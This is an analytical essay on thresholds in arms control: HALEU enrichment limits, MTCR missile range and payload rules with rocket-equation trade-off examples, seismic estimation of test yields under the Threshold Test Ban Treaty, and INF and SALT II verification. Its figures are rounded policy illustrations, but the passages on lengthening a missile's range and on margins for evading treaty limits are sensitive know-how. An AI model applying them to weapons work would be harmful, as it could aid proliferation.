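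The objection about fuel types also needs a separate answer for each fuel. A thief would find it harder to extract uranium from tiny grains sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic than from plain metal fuel, but a rule based on enrichment alone treats the two fuels alike.

### Settling just under the line

According to Kemp and colleagues, more uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design, and some very small reactors lose so many neutrons that they need HALEU to start. HEU would be better still, but governments discourage it, so designs cluster just below 20 per cent. Lyman told Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, that TerraPower's Natrium reactor would use fuel averaging 18.5 per cent and Oklo's small Aurora reactor 19.75 per cent.

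The rule permits these fuels, so the designers are not evading it. The same line made older research reactors safer from a proliferation standpoint, because operators who switched from 90 per cent uranium to 19.75 per cent gave up far more dangerous fuel. For new power reactors, it encourages higher enrichment. Earlier designs run on 3 to 5 per cent, and a designer who moves to 19.75 per cent gains efficiency without leaving the LEU class.

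Reactor designs will cluster just below any sharp enrichment limit, so it matters how dangerous the material is there. If Kemp and colleagues are right, fuel at 11.9 per cent would be useless for a practical weapon, and a cluster at that level would do little harm. Reactors that cannot run on such fuel would bear the cost. Kemp and colleagues expect only modest economic consequences for many designs, which implies larger ones for the rest.

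A sliding scale would remove the incentive to stop at 19.75 per cent, and one already exists in the same safeguards system. The formula for exempting small amounts of material from safeguards weights uranium below 20 per cent by the square of its enrichment. Purely as an illustration, the last column below applies that weighting to the SQ, with 125 kg at 20 per cent as the fixed point.

| Enrichment | One SQ now | With the line at 10% | On a sliding scale |
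|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,875 kg | 1,875 kg | 3,125 kg |
| 10% | 750 kg | 250 kg | 500 kg |
| 12% | 625 kg | 208 kg | 347 kg |
| 19.75% | 380 kg | 127 kg | 128 kg |
| 20% | 125 kg | 125 kg | 125 kg |

The scale would be stricter for HALEU and more lenient for ordinary reactor fuel. But inspectors would need a separate SQ for each enrichment level and a matching scale for detection times. A government could also no longer tell at a glance which class its fuel was in.

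### A rule for research stocks applied to tonnes

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff thought 100 kg of uranium-235 would be enough to start the whole export programme, which they expected to cover between three and fifty research facilities. That amount is contained in 500 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Lyman estimates that reactors now under development each need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU. A core with 5 tonnes at 18.5 per cent would contain 925 kg of uranium-235, more than nine times the 1954 amount. It would count as 12 SQs under the LEU value and 37 under the HEU value.

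The reasons for ignoring quantity no longer apply at that scale, since a thief or a government would need only one reactor's fuel. Unlike the 1954 cap, the 20 per cent rule does not force regulators to look again when stocks grow. The NRC has acknowledged that sites with HALEU may need additional security measures, but the enrichment line remains at 20 per cent.

Kemp and colleagues also warn that countries with HALEU reactors could be only days from a bomb. Like the IAEA's conversion times, this assumes a state has everything ready except the uranium parts. But the IAEA's estimate of 3 to 12 months for HALEU includes time for further enrichment, so it is far too long if HALEU can practically be used in a bomb without that step.

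### The review and the build-up of supply

In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, responded to the *Science* article by saying it was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science (NNSA, 2025). Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, named reactor type and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as the factors that matter, a broader test than enrichment alone. She left office that month with the change of administration, and there has been no public sign since then that work on the report has begun.

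Work on supply has moved faster. The enrichment company Centrus had delivered 900 kg of HALEU to the Department of Energy by mid-2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *Centrus delivers nearly 2,000 pounds of HALEU to DOE*, 2025). The department also planned to dilute about 2.2 tonnes of surplus HEU into about 3.1 tonnes of HALEU. In 2026 a cargo of HALEU from Japan became the largest international uranium shipment in NNSA's history, according to World Nuclear News' *USA and Japan mark historic HALEU shipment*. In July the department made a third round of conditional allocations, covering a small reactor for the US Air Force and a NASA mission to Mars (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026).

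NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) lists diluting HEU into HALEU for industry among the services of the agency's non-proliferation office. Dilution removes HEU, the more dangerous material, but it also means that the agency that would commission the review helps supply the fuel under review. Kemp and colleagues anticipated this kind of conflict of interest in the Department of Energy, so they wanted an independent body to check the laboratories' work.

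They also wanted an early answer, before companies committed to designs that a lower limit would rule out. There may still be time, since *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, finds that HALEU supply may not meet demand in the near term.

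## Performance as the criterion: missile range and payload

Governments that control missile exports classify finished products and their parts by performance, meaning how much a rocket or drone can carry and how far. An enrichment level, by contrast, describes a material before anyone has built anything with it.

### What follows from each category

A threshold of 500 kg payload and 300 km range separates Category I of the MTCR list from the rest, but the rules within Category I vary. The strictest is that partner governments will not authorise the export of production facilities for Category I systems "until further notice", wording that has been in the MTCR guidelines since 1987. The rule is probably this strict because a country that buys a plant can make as many missiles as it wants and sell the surplus.

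For other Category I items, governments may override the presumption of refusal, but only on "rare occasions". The exporting government must first get a binding promise from the buyer's government to use the item only for its stated purpose, and not to modify, copy or resell it without consent. It must also take responsibility for making sure that the buyer keeps to these terms.

| What the buyer wants | Rule for the exporting government |
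|---|---|
| A plant for making Category I systems | No export until further notice |
| A Category I system or major subsystem | Strong presumption of refusal; rare exceptions with binding assurances |
| Any missile, or any listed item, judged to be meant for weapons of mass destruction | Strong presumption of refusal |
| Anything else on the list (Category II) | Case-by-case decision |

The MTCR annex also sets thresholds for major subsystems. A rocket engine is in Category I if its total impulse (the propellant mass multiplied by the speed of the exhaust) reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds, which takes about half a tonne of propellant, far less than a Scud missile burns. A guidance set is in Category I if it is accurate to 3.33 per cent of the range or better, meaning that half of the shots over 300 km land within 10 km of the target. The threshold covers very crude equipment, since a miss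 of 10 km is far too large for a conventional warhead and poor even for a small nuclear one.

A system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied.

### Where the two numbers came from

In the mid-1970s, American officials began to ask whether missiles needed different treatment from other arms. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a study by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that outlined two options. The United States could sort buyers by their promises, helping only countries that agreed to keep their rocket programmes peaceful, or it could organise export controls that sorted the technology by its characteristics.

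In November 1982, President Reagan signed a directive on nuclear-capable missiles. The officials behind it were worried about rocket programmes in Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, all of which depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. Speier (1995) gives a first-hand account in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* of the talks that followed among the Group of Seven: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany. The seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

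*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Richard Speier, one of the main American negotiators, on why these values were chosen. Five hundred kilograms was the mass of "a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon", and 300 km was the strategic distance in the most compact regions where a nuclear war seemed likely. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) takes these regions to be mainly the Middle East.

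The 500 kg payload figure was cautious, since the bombs dropped on Japan each weighed more than four tonnes and a 500 kg weapon already implies a fair amount of design work. The range figure was chosen partly for convenience. The Canadian government, cited in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994), gave the same strategic reason for 300 km but added that the figure was a convenient, workable and achievable basis for export controls.

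At the 1987 press conference, an American official gave two reasons for leaving out manned aircraft. Missiles offered greater speed and surprise, and comparable controls were not feasible for an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The first reason concerns danger, but the second is commercial and would apply equally to any other weapon that enough countries already sold.

### How the annex measures range and payload

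A seller could try to describe a missile so that it falls below the threshold, but the annex rules out most ways of doing this.

Governments judge a system's range by its design, assuming full tanks. For a rocket, the exporting government assumes the trajectory that carries it furthest, in a standard atmosphere without wind. For a drone, it assumes the most fuel-efficient speed and height and a one-way flight, so a drone that can fly out 150 km and return has a range of 300 km. Governments ignore operating limits, so a drone with enough fuel to fly 1,000 km has a range of 1,000 km even if its radio link reaches only 100 km.

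Payload includes more than the warhead. For a ballistic missile, it includes the explosive, the arming and fuzing devices, any decoys, and the supports that can be removed without weakening the missile's structure. If the warhead travels in a separate re-entry vehicle, which is built to survive the fall back through the atmosphere, the whole vehicle counts as payload. For a satellite launcher, payload means the satellites and the adapters that hold them, including any small motors that move them to their final orbit.

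These definitions still leave a loophole, because a missile's range depends on its load, and it flies further with a lighter one. The annex therefore directs governments to take account of "the ability to trade off" range and payload when they review an export. They must assess whether the missile could carry 500 kg over 300 km, whatever load the seller quotes.

### The trade-off in numbers

The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its propellant, before any losses:

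Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here *u* is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass left after the propellant has burned. The following figures are rounded assumptions for a missile roughly the size of a Scud-B, a Soviet design that many countries bought: 1,100 kg of empty structure and engine, 3,750 kg of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With a payload of 1,000 kg, the missile weighs 5,850 kg at launch and 2,100 kg after the burn, which gives 2,300 × ln(5,850 / 2,100), or about 2,356 metres per second.

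Gravity and air resistance reduce this speed while the engine runs. The example uses an assumed loss of 640 metres per second, chosen so that the missile flies 300 km with the 1,000 kg payload. After the burn the missile coasts, and over a flat Earth with no air its maximum range is *v*² / *g*, where *v* is the remaining speed and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

| Payload | Launch mass | Speed before losses | Speed after losses | Range |
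|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 5,850 kg | 2,356 m/s | 1,716 m/s | 300 km |
| 750 kg | 5,600 kg | 2,547 m/s | 1,907 m/s | 371 km |
| 500 kg | 5,350 kg | 2,776 m/s | 2,136 m/s | 465 km |
| 250 kg | 5,100 kg | 3,057 m/s | 2,417 m/s | 596 km |

Halving the payload from 1,000 kg to 500 kg cuts the launch mass by less than 9 per cent but increases the range by 55 per cent. The payload is nearly half of the mass the engine is still pushing at the end of the burn, so halving it raises the final speed by about a quarter, and range grows with the square of speed. These gains are probably slightly overstated, since a lighter, faster missile loses more speed to air resistance.

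Bowen gives the Scud-B a range of 280 km, which on its own would put the missile outside Category I. If that is its range with a one-tonne payload, however, the same calculation gives about 440 km with 500 kg, well inside Category I. China's M-11, developed for export in the 1980s, also had a range of 280 km, so its category depends on the payload it carries at that range.

To make the al-Hussein, the missile it fired in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq cut the Scud's warhead and lengthened its tanks to hold about a tonne more propellant. Assuming 500 kg of payload, 4,800 kg of propellant and 1,200 kg of structure, the calculation gives a range of about 610 km, close to the 600 to 650 km usually quoted. Roughly half of the gain over the original 300 km comes from the lighter payload and half from the added propellant. The longer burn also makes the missile lose more speed to gravity, and another 100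 metres per second of losses would reduce the range to about 560 km. However, some estimates put the warhead below 500 kg, which would make up for that reduction.

According to a study of missile defence published by the Nautilus Institute, the redesign made the missile aerodynamically unstable, though there was no evidence that this kept it from reaching its designed range.

The trade-off rule covers a buyer who puts a lighter payload on the missile as sold, but not one who cuts the missile open and adds a section of tank. To prevent such changes, the regime relies on the promise not to modify the missile. The Soviet Union, which supplied most of the complete missiles sold in the 1970s and 1980s, was not part of the regime.

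Drones also involve a trade-off, because fuel and payload compete for the same lifting capacity. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* describes a planned South Korean drone with 2,000 kg of fuel. Its maker could replace some of the fuel with a 500 kg warhead and still have a weapon that flew further than 300 km, so there was doubt whether the drone would go ahead with a full fuel load. The article also mentions a South Korean cruise missile with a range of 1,500 km, which is permitted because its payload is limited.

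### Why a satellite launcher meets the same test

A missile must reach about 1.7 km per second after losses to travel 300 km, while a satellite in low orbit needs about 7.8 km per second. A rocket that can put even a small satellite into orbit can therefore usually carry 500 kg over 300 km without its upper stages. It lacks a re-entry vehicle, which the annex lists separately as a Category I subsystem.

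The United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners that controls on missiles would fail without controls on launchers. The partners had reason to hesitate because they would have to license civilian goods as well as munitions and risked quarrels with developing countries, and some had joint space projects with countries outside the group.

An Argentine project soon supported the American position. Argentina presented the Condor II, a rocket with a projected range of 800 to 1,000 km, as a satellite launcher. Firms in several Western European countries, including some countries that had just joined the regime, supplied the project. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the aim was to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. The project ended in 1990. Purpose would have been the wrong criterion here because the declared purpose was false, though one case does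 not show that launcher programmes generally hide missile programmes.

A 1995 American intelligence estimate took the opposing view, judging that turning a space launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as hard as developing the missile from scratch. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that the estimate presented such assumptions as facts. The estimate's argument is weaker at 300 km in any case, because a launcher has far more performance than that range requires.

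Washington also used the threshold to judge states. According to Spector, it supported some countries' membership only if they gave up Category I systems, and it required South Africa to end launcher programmes that could have had military uses. India joined in 2016 without any such condition, as France, Britain, Russia and the United States had before it. Countries with accepted nuclear arsenals kept the large rockets they had built, and India was treated as one of these countries, eight years after nuclear suppliers had exempted it from their normal rule.

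### The 1993 extension to intended use

The 1987 MTCR text covered only the delivery of nuclear weapons, and its payload threshold made sense only for them, because a few dozen kilograms of a chemical or biological agent can be a serious weapon. When asked in Parliament in June 1990 whether it was considering lower limits, the British government replied that it had no plans to change the existing ones (Hansard, 1990).

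After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found that it had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles. In 1992 and 1993 the partners agreed on additional controls but kept the 500 kg payload and 300 km range limits. Ozga points out that members regularly sold smaller missiles to countries outside the regime, so a lower payload limit would have restricted some of their ordinary arms trade.

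This revision extended the guidelines to the delivery of all weapons of mass destruction and introduced the presumption of refusal for any missile meant for that use. A government must judge the buyer's intention from "all available, persuasive information". The partners also added Item 19 to the annex, which covers rockets and drones that can fly 300 km, whatever the payload. These are in Category II, so they need a licence but do not face a presumption of refusal unless they are meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

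The intent rule resembles the general purpose criterion for chemicals, since both depend on what somebody plans to do with an item. It has a weakness in a regime where each government decides for itself, because a government that wants the sale can find the information unpersuasive and no other body can overrule it. Ozga wrote only that the changes tightened control "in theory". The new range entry depends much less on good faith, because whether a rocket can reach 300 km is a question of fact.

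Two other controls cover items that the range and payload limits would miss. The annex lists drones of any range that can fly by themselves or out of the operator's sight and that carry a sprayer holding more than 20 litres. Such a drone may be a crop duster, but it could also spread an agent over a town. In 2003, the partners added the catch-all clause for unlisted items, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (2024).

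### Large drones and the 800 km/h line

The founders deliberately put reconnaissance drones in Category I. According to congressional testimony from about 1997, published by Iran Watch, such drones are interchangeable with cruise missiles, as space launchers are with ballistic missiles. The classification inconvenienced few people in the 1980s, but large, slow drones that circle for many hours with cameras or light weapons later became standard military equipment. The biggest have enough fuel and lifting capacity to pass both thresholds, so they face the presumption of refusal.

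Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes how the United States tried to change the rule, starting in 2017. The United States circulated a paper at that year's plenary, and in March 2018 it proposed to the regime's technical experts that drones below a certain maximum speed should count as Category II. The proposal included a method for determining a drone's speed and a definition of "cruise missile" that would keep cruise missiles in Category I. American officials revised the proposal several times in response to their partners' comments.

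The partners did not adopt it, and on 24 July 2020 the Trump administration went ahead alone, deciding to treat selected Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II. Ford (2020), the State Department official responsible, presented this in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as implementing the presumption of refusal, not as a departure from it. Commerce Department rules followed in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy.

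A speed limit makes some sense given the founders' reasons. The missile in the worked example would cover its 300 km in about five minutes. A drone would need more than 22 minutes at 800 km/h and 45 minutes at 400 km/h, which gives air defences more time to find it. But slowness matters less if the target has no air defences, or if the drone carries a chemical agent and arrives at night. The Congressional Research Service says the speed criterion's effect on proliferation is unclear.

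In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, case by case and under its general policy on conventional arms, which takes non-proliferation into account. The MTCR has exempted manned aircraft completely since 1987. Its annex still listed drones in Category I, but American licensing officials would now treat them more like the exempt aircraft.

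The Commerce Department's rule of 13 August 2026 changed a national security control on smaller commercial drones but kept the separate missile control. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department raised the national security control's endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped its test of how well a drone copes with gusts of wind. The missile control still covers any drone that can fly 300 km with any payload or that carries a sprayer of more than 20 litres. The department also added a missile control to its entry for certain military drones.

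The range and endurance thresholds roughly match for a drone that cruises at 100 km/h, which covers 300 km in three hours, but one that cruises at 200 km/h reaches the missile control's range limit after an hour and a half. The department said it moved the endurance limit because most commercial drones already exceeded 30 minutes and universities openly teach the underlying knowledge. These reasons concern how widely available the technology is rather than how dangerous the drones are. On the same day, the president imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones, so helping American manufacturers was plainly part of the purpose.

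### Had the criterion outlived its purpose?

Critics of the old rule argue that it restricted the wrong machines. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* calls the inclusion of drones counterproductive to the regime's core purpose of stopping the spread of ballistic and cruise missiles for weapons of mass destruction. The 500 kg payload threshold was based on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, which few buyers of surveillance drones have. RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the American government, published reports in 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles. Meanwhile, other sellers were taking over the drone market.

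This is a fairly convincing description of the drones, at least the slow ones. The rule was flagging drones that did not warrant it. It is less clear that the rule needed replacing, since the guidelines already allow rare exceptions with assurances, and the United States had sold Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The presumption of denial prevented routine sales to a longer list of customers, and whether that was a failure depends on who the customers are.

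The argument against the American change is mostly about precedent. Vann Van Diepen, who led American policy on the regime for most of the years from 1991 to 2016, warned in a February 2018 speech that if Category I were relaxed for drones, partners could later use the same reasoning for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which also play a growing part in ordinary warfare. He was speaking about a change agreed by all the partners. When one member makes the change alone, the others cannot negotiate its limits. Another government could decide that its own product is really a conventional weapon and cite the same clause, which leaves export decisions to each government's sovereign judgement.

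The new reading of Category I also lets American companies make sales that partners keeping to the old reading give up. Bowen writes that the seven founders agreed on common rules partly so that none would gain a commercial advantage over the rest. Partners can tolerate one difference in interpretation, but each new one makes restraint more expensive for those who still practise it.

The American government can reply that it first spent three years asking the other members to agree on a change, and that the consensus rule let a single determined opponent block it.

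### Changing the annex, and sellers outside the regime

Technical experts from the partner countries work out amendments to the annex, and all the partners have to agree to them. The seven partners in 1987 were fairly like-minded. There are now 35, including Russia and India, and the records of their meetings are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell which partner blocked a change. The partners have regularly agreed on small technical corrections, but they have never changed the 500 kg and 300 km values, and the March 2024 edition still has no speed test for drones.

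Amendments do not bind other sellers, though some have accepted them. Since 2014, a state can register as a formal adherent by promising in writing to follow the guidelines and the annex, including later changes. Spector counted three by 2018: Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. The annex has also affected buyers and sellers who were not consulted. The UN Security Council used it to define which missile goods states could not send to Iran and North Korea. The Council barred almost everything on the list, so the distinction between the categories largely disappeared.

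Sellers outside the regime were a problem from the beginning. In March 1988, eleven months after the regime's launch, it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km, nine times the threshold. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy argued that a supply-side regime can work only while its members alone hold the key technology, and that this had stopped being true some time before. North Korea was already exporting, and the author expected Iran, Iraq and Syria to follow.

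The record is better than that argument suggests. Spector lists programmes in Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Taiwan, Libya and several Eastern European countries that ended or shrank while the regime was in force. He adds that changes of government, the Soviet collapse and the Gulf War helped in nearly all of them, so the threshold was at most one cause. He also lists five countries whose ballistic missiles kept improving while they were outside the regime: Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, which later joined. Ozga judged in 1994 that the regime slows the spread of missiles but cannot stop it, and that still fits both lists.

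Drones are harder to control than ballistic missiles because more countries can make them. Press reports and independent experts say China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but is not a partner. In December 2018, an Emirati representative told the Congressional Research Service that his government neither made nor sold such drones, so it had no policy on exporting them and needed none.

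## Capability inferred from tests: explosive yield, range and warhead counts

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote treaties that judged capability from tests, which each could observe from outside the other's territory. They did so because an inspector cannot tell a bomb's yield or a missile's range by looking at it, and because rivals in an arms control treaty do not exchange the drawings that let an exporting government work out a missile's range.

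### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, bars them from testing nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it until 1990, but in 1976 each said it would respect the limit. Since a device can explode with more force than its designers predicted, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

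An earlier treaty had already confined their tests to underground sites, so American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains the method. Analysts usually began with P waves, the compression waves that arrive first, at stations more than 2,000 km from the explosion. They calculated a magnitude:

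*m* = log(*A* / *T*) + *B*

Here *A* is the size of the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *B* corrects for distance. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, *Y*, with a second formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* × log *Y* + *c*

Analysts found *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. The last term, *c*, corrects for differences between test sites.

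### Hot rock in Nevada, cold rock in Kazakhstan

The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same explosion therefore registers a larger P-wave magnitude at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists estimated the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units by comparing P waves with surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot zone.

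The American government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret. If *b* is 0.8, a typical value, and the true gap is 0.35, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would give these results:

| Correction that analysts apply | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 410 kilotons |
| 0.15 | About 270 kilotons |
| 0.25 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | About 110 kilotons |

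An error of 0.1 in the correction was thus enough to make a legal test look like a clear violation, and an error in the other direction would have hidden real violations. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

### The charge of Soviet cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Critics of the charge pointed to the correction for differences between the test sites. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the claims of cheating to a failure to account properly for those differences.

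The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons. Analysts who applied the same method to American tests found about as many above the limit. One would expect this if both countries were testing up to the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure slightly above it.

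The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons from P waves alone, using a correction of 0.35. Adding surface waves where available brought the average to 150 kilotons. They had chosen 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave agree, so the result depends on the surface-wave estimates being accurate.

Accusers also noted that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty. The increase would be suspicious if the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit from the start. But the Soviet Union may have been moving its larger tests there from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya.

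### How large the error was

The State Department described the uncertainty in yield estimates as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the best estimate in 95 cases out of 100. A Pentagon official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this gave a misleading picture of the opportunity to cheat. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000.

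The second figure assumes that the errors are independent. According to the same study, most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests came from the site correction, and a wrong correction would shift every yield estimate in the same direction. A country that knew the correction was too large could exploit it repeatedly. The compound odds were therefore much less reassuring before calibration (measuring a few explosions of known yield at the site) than after it.

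The reasoning that inspectors use for missing plutonium also works here. Suppose analysts accept a 5 per cent chance of falsely accusing a country that tests at exactly 150 kilotons. If errors are normally distributed in the logarithm of yield, the results for a single test are as follows:

| Uncertainty factor | True yield if the estimate is 150 kt | Estimate that triggers an accusation | Yield that analysts would catch 95% of the time |
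|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 to 300 kt | 270 kt | 480 kt |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 kt | 210 kt | 300 kt |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt | 190 kt | 230 kt |

Most seismologists believed that combining several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the uncertainty factor in yield estimates at the Soviet site from 2 to about 1.5. At 1.5, a single test would have to reach about 230 kilotons before analysts could be nearly sure that it had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Calibration could reduce the factor to 1.3, the accuracy already possible in Nevada.

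### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests directly with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable and shortens its electrical circuit, so instruments on the surface can track the shock front. The front moves faster after a larger explosion.

The shock front's position changes little with yield. One formula from Los Alamos puts the front 15.1 metres from the centre one millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, and 15.9 metres after a 200-kiloton one. An error of a metre in surveying the hole changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the rock. For one small explosion in loose sediment, the formula gave only 30 to 82 per cent of the true yield.

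In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. This Joint Verification Experiment gave American seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield Americans had measured beside the device. They could compare that yield with the seismic signals recorded far away and use the result to reassess old tests and assess new ones.

In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new verification protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, it provides for seismic monitoring and for measurements like CORRTEX's when the planned yield exceeds 50 kilotons. This threshold leaves a wide margin, since a device planned at 50 kilotons would need more than three times its planned yield to exceed the 150-kiloton limit.

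van der Vink and Paine describe the Senate's unanimous consent on 25 September 1990 as the end of a debate of nearly a decade. The treaty took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American teams never used the new rights at a Soviet explosion.

Hiding a test was less of a problem under the 150-kiloton limit than it would have been under a lower one. Setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity can reduce its seismic signal by a factor of about 70, though by much less at high frequencies. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be feasible in salt up to about 10 kilotons. Most experts believed that stations inside the Soviet Union and strict testing rules would make it possible to monitor a limit of around 5 kilotons.

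### Range and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it.

For a new ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance it had flown in a test. For a new cruise missile, it meant the distance the missile could fly in its normal mode before its fuel ran out. If one missile of a type had a banned range, the whole type was illegal.

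Classifying a missile by its longest test has a weakness at the upper boundary. Russia's RS-26 ballistic missile reportedly flew about 5,800 km in a 2012 test and about 2,000 km in later ones. The first flight was enough to class it as an intercontinental missile, which the INF Treaty allowed, even if Russia meant to use it at shorter range.

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty concerned a cruise missile, the 9M729, and an exception for testing. A country could test a long-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile only on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, which set out the American case in late 2018, says Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Taken separately, the first flights could have been legal tests of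 a naval missile, and the second legal tests of a short-range one.

The evidence of a violation therefore came from combining two sets of flights. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that a missile already tested to the longer range would break the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a road-mobile launcher. The case depended on showing that both sets of flights used the same missile. Measuring the distance was much easier, since the long flights were far over the threshold.

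Outsiders could not check that link. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. The United States did not publish the flight data. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. That is a reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also makes the charge harder to judge.

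Russia denied the charge throughout. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. A year later, an American official publicly named the missile (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). According to Coats, Russia admitted only then that the missile existed, and said its range was legal. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister and gave a maximum range of 480 km. The United States dismissed this because a canister on display does not show how far a missile flies.

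The United States was an interested party, but its account is specific, and according to Coats, Russia never explained the long flights from the fixed launcher. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes a later report in which the United States accused Russia of trying "to covertly exploit a treaty exception". A stricter rule would have banned all long-range cruise missile tests from land, but it would also have made legal naval missiles harder to develop. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

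### Counting warheads by type

By the 1970s both countries had missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. Satellites could count launch silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In November 1975 an American paper on the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* still listed MIRV verification as unresolved.

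The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, classified missiles and launchers by type. If either country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if some carried only one warhead. Likewise, if a type of launcher had been developed and tested for MIRVed missiles, all launchers of that type counted towards the ceilings, except those for testing and training. The ceilings were 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

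The treaty applied this rule strictly to Soviet missile fields near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine. The Soviet Union said that some silos there held single-warhead missiles, but those silos looked much like the ones for MIRVed missiles, so the treaty counted all the launchers in both areas as MIRVed.

SALT II also capped the number of warheads per missile at the highest number tested by May 1979. For the American Minuteman III this was seven, although the United States had deployed it with no more than three and promised to keep to that number. Other rules made it harder to conceal a larger capacity:

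- During a test, each manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead counted, whether or not the missile released one.
- Multiple warheads could not be lighter than the lightest already tested on that type, so a country could not fit a larger number of smaller ones.
- Neither side could encrypt telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test, if this impeded verification.

The telemetry rule left room for argument over which data the other side needed. The later START treaty largely banned encryption.

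A country could take an aircraft out of a strict class only by making a visible change related to what the aircraft could do. For instance, the Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that satellite images would show they could not serve as heavy bombers.

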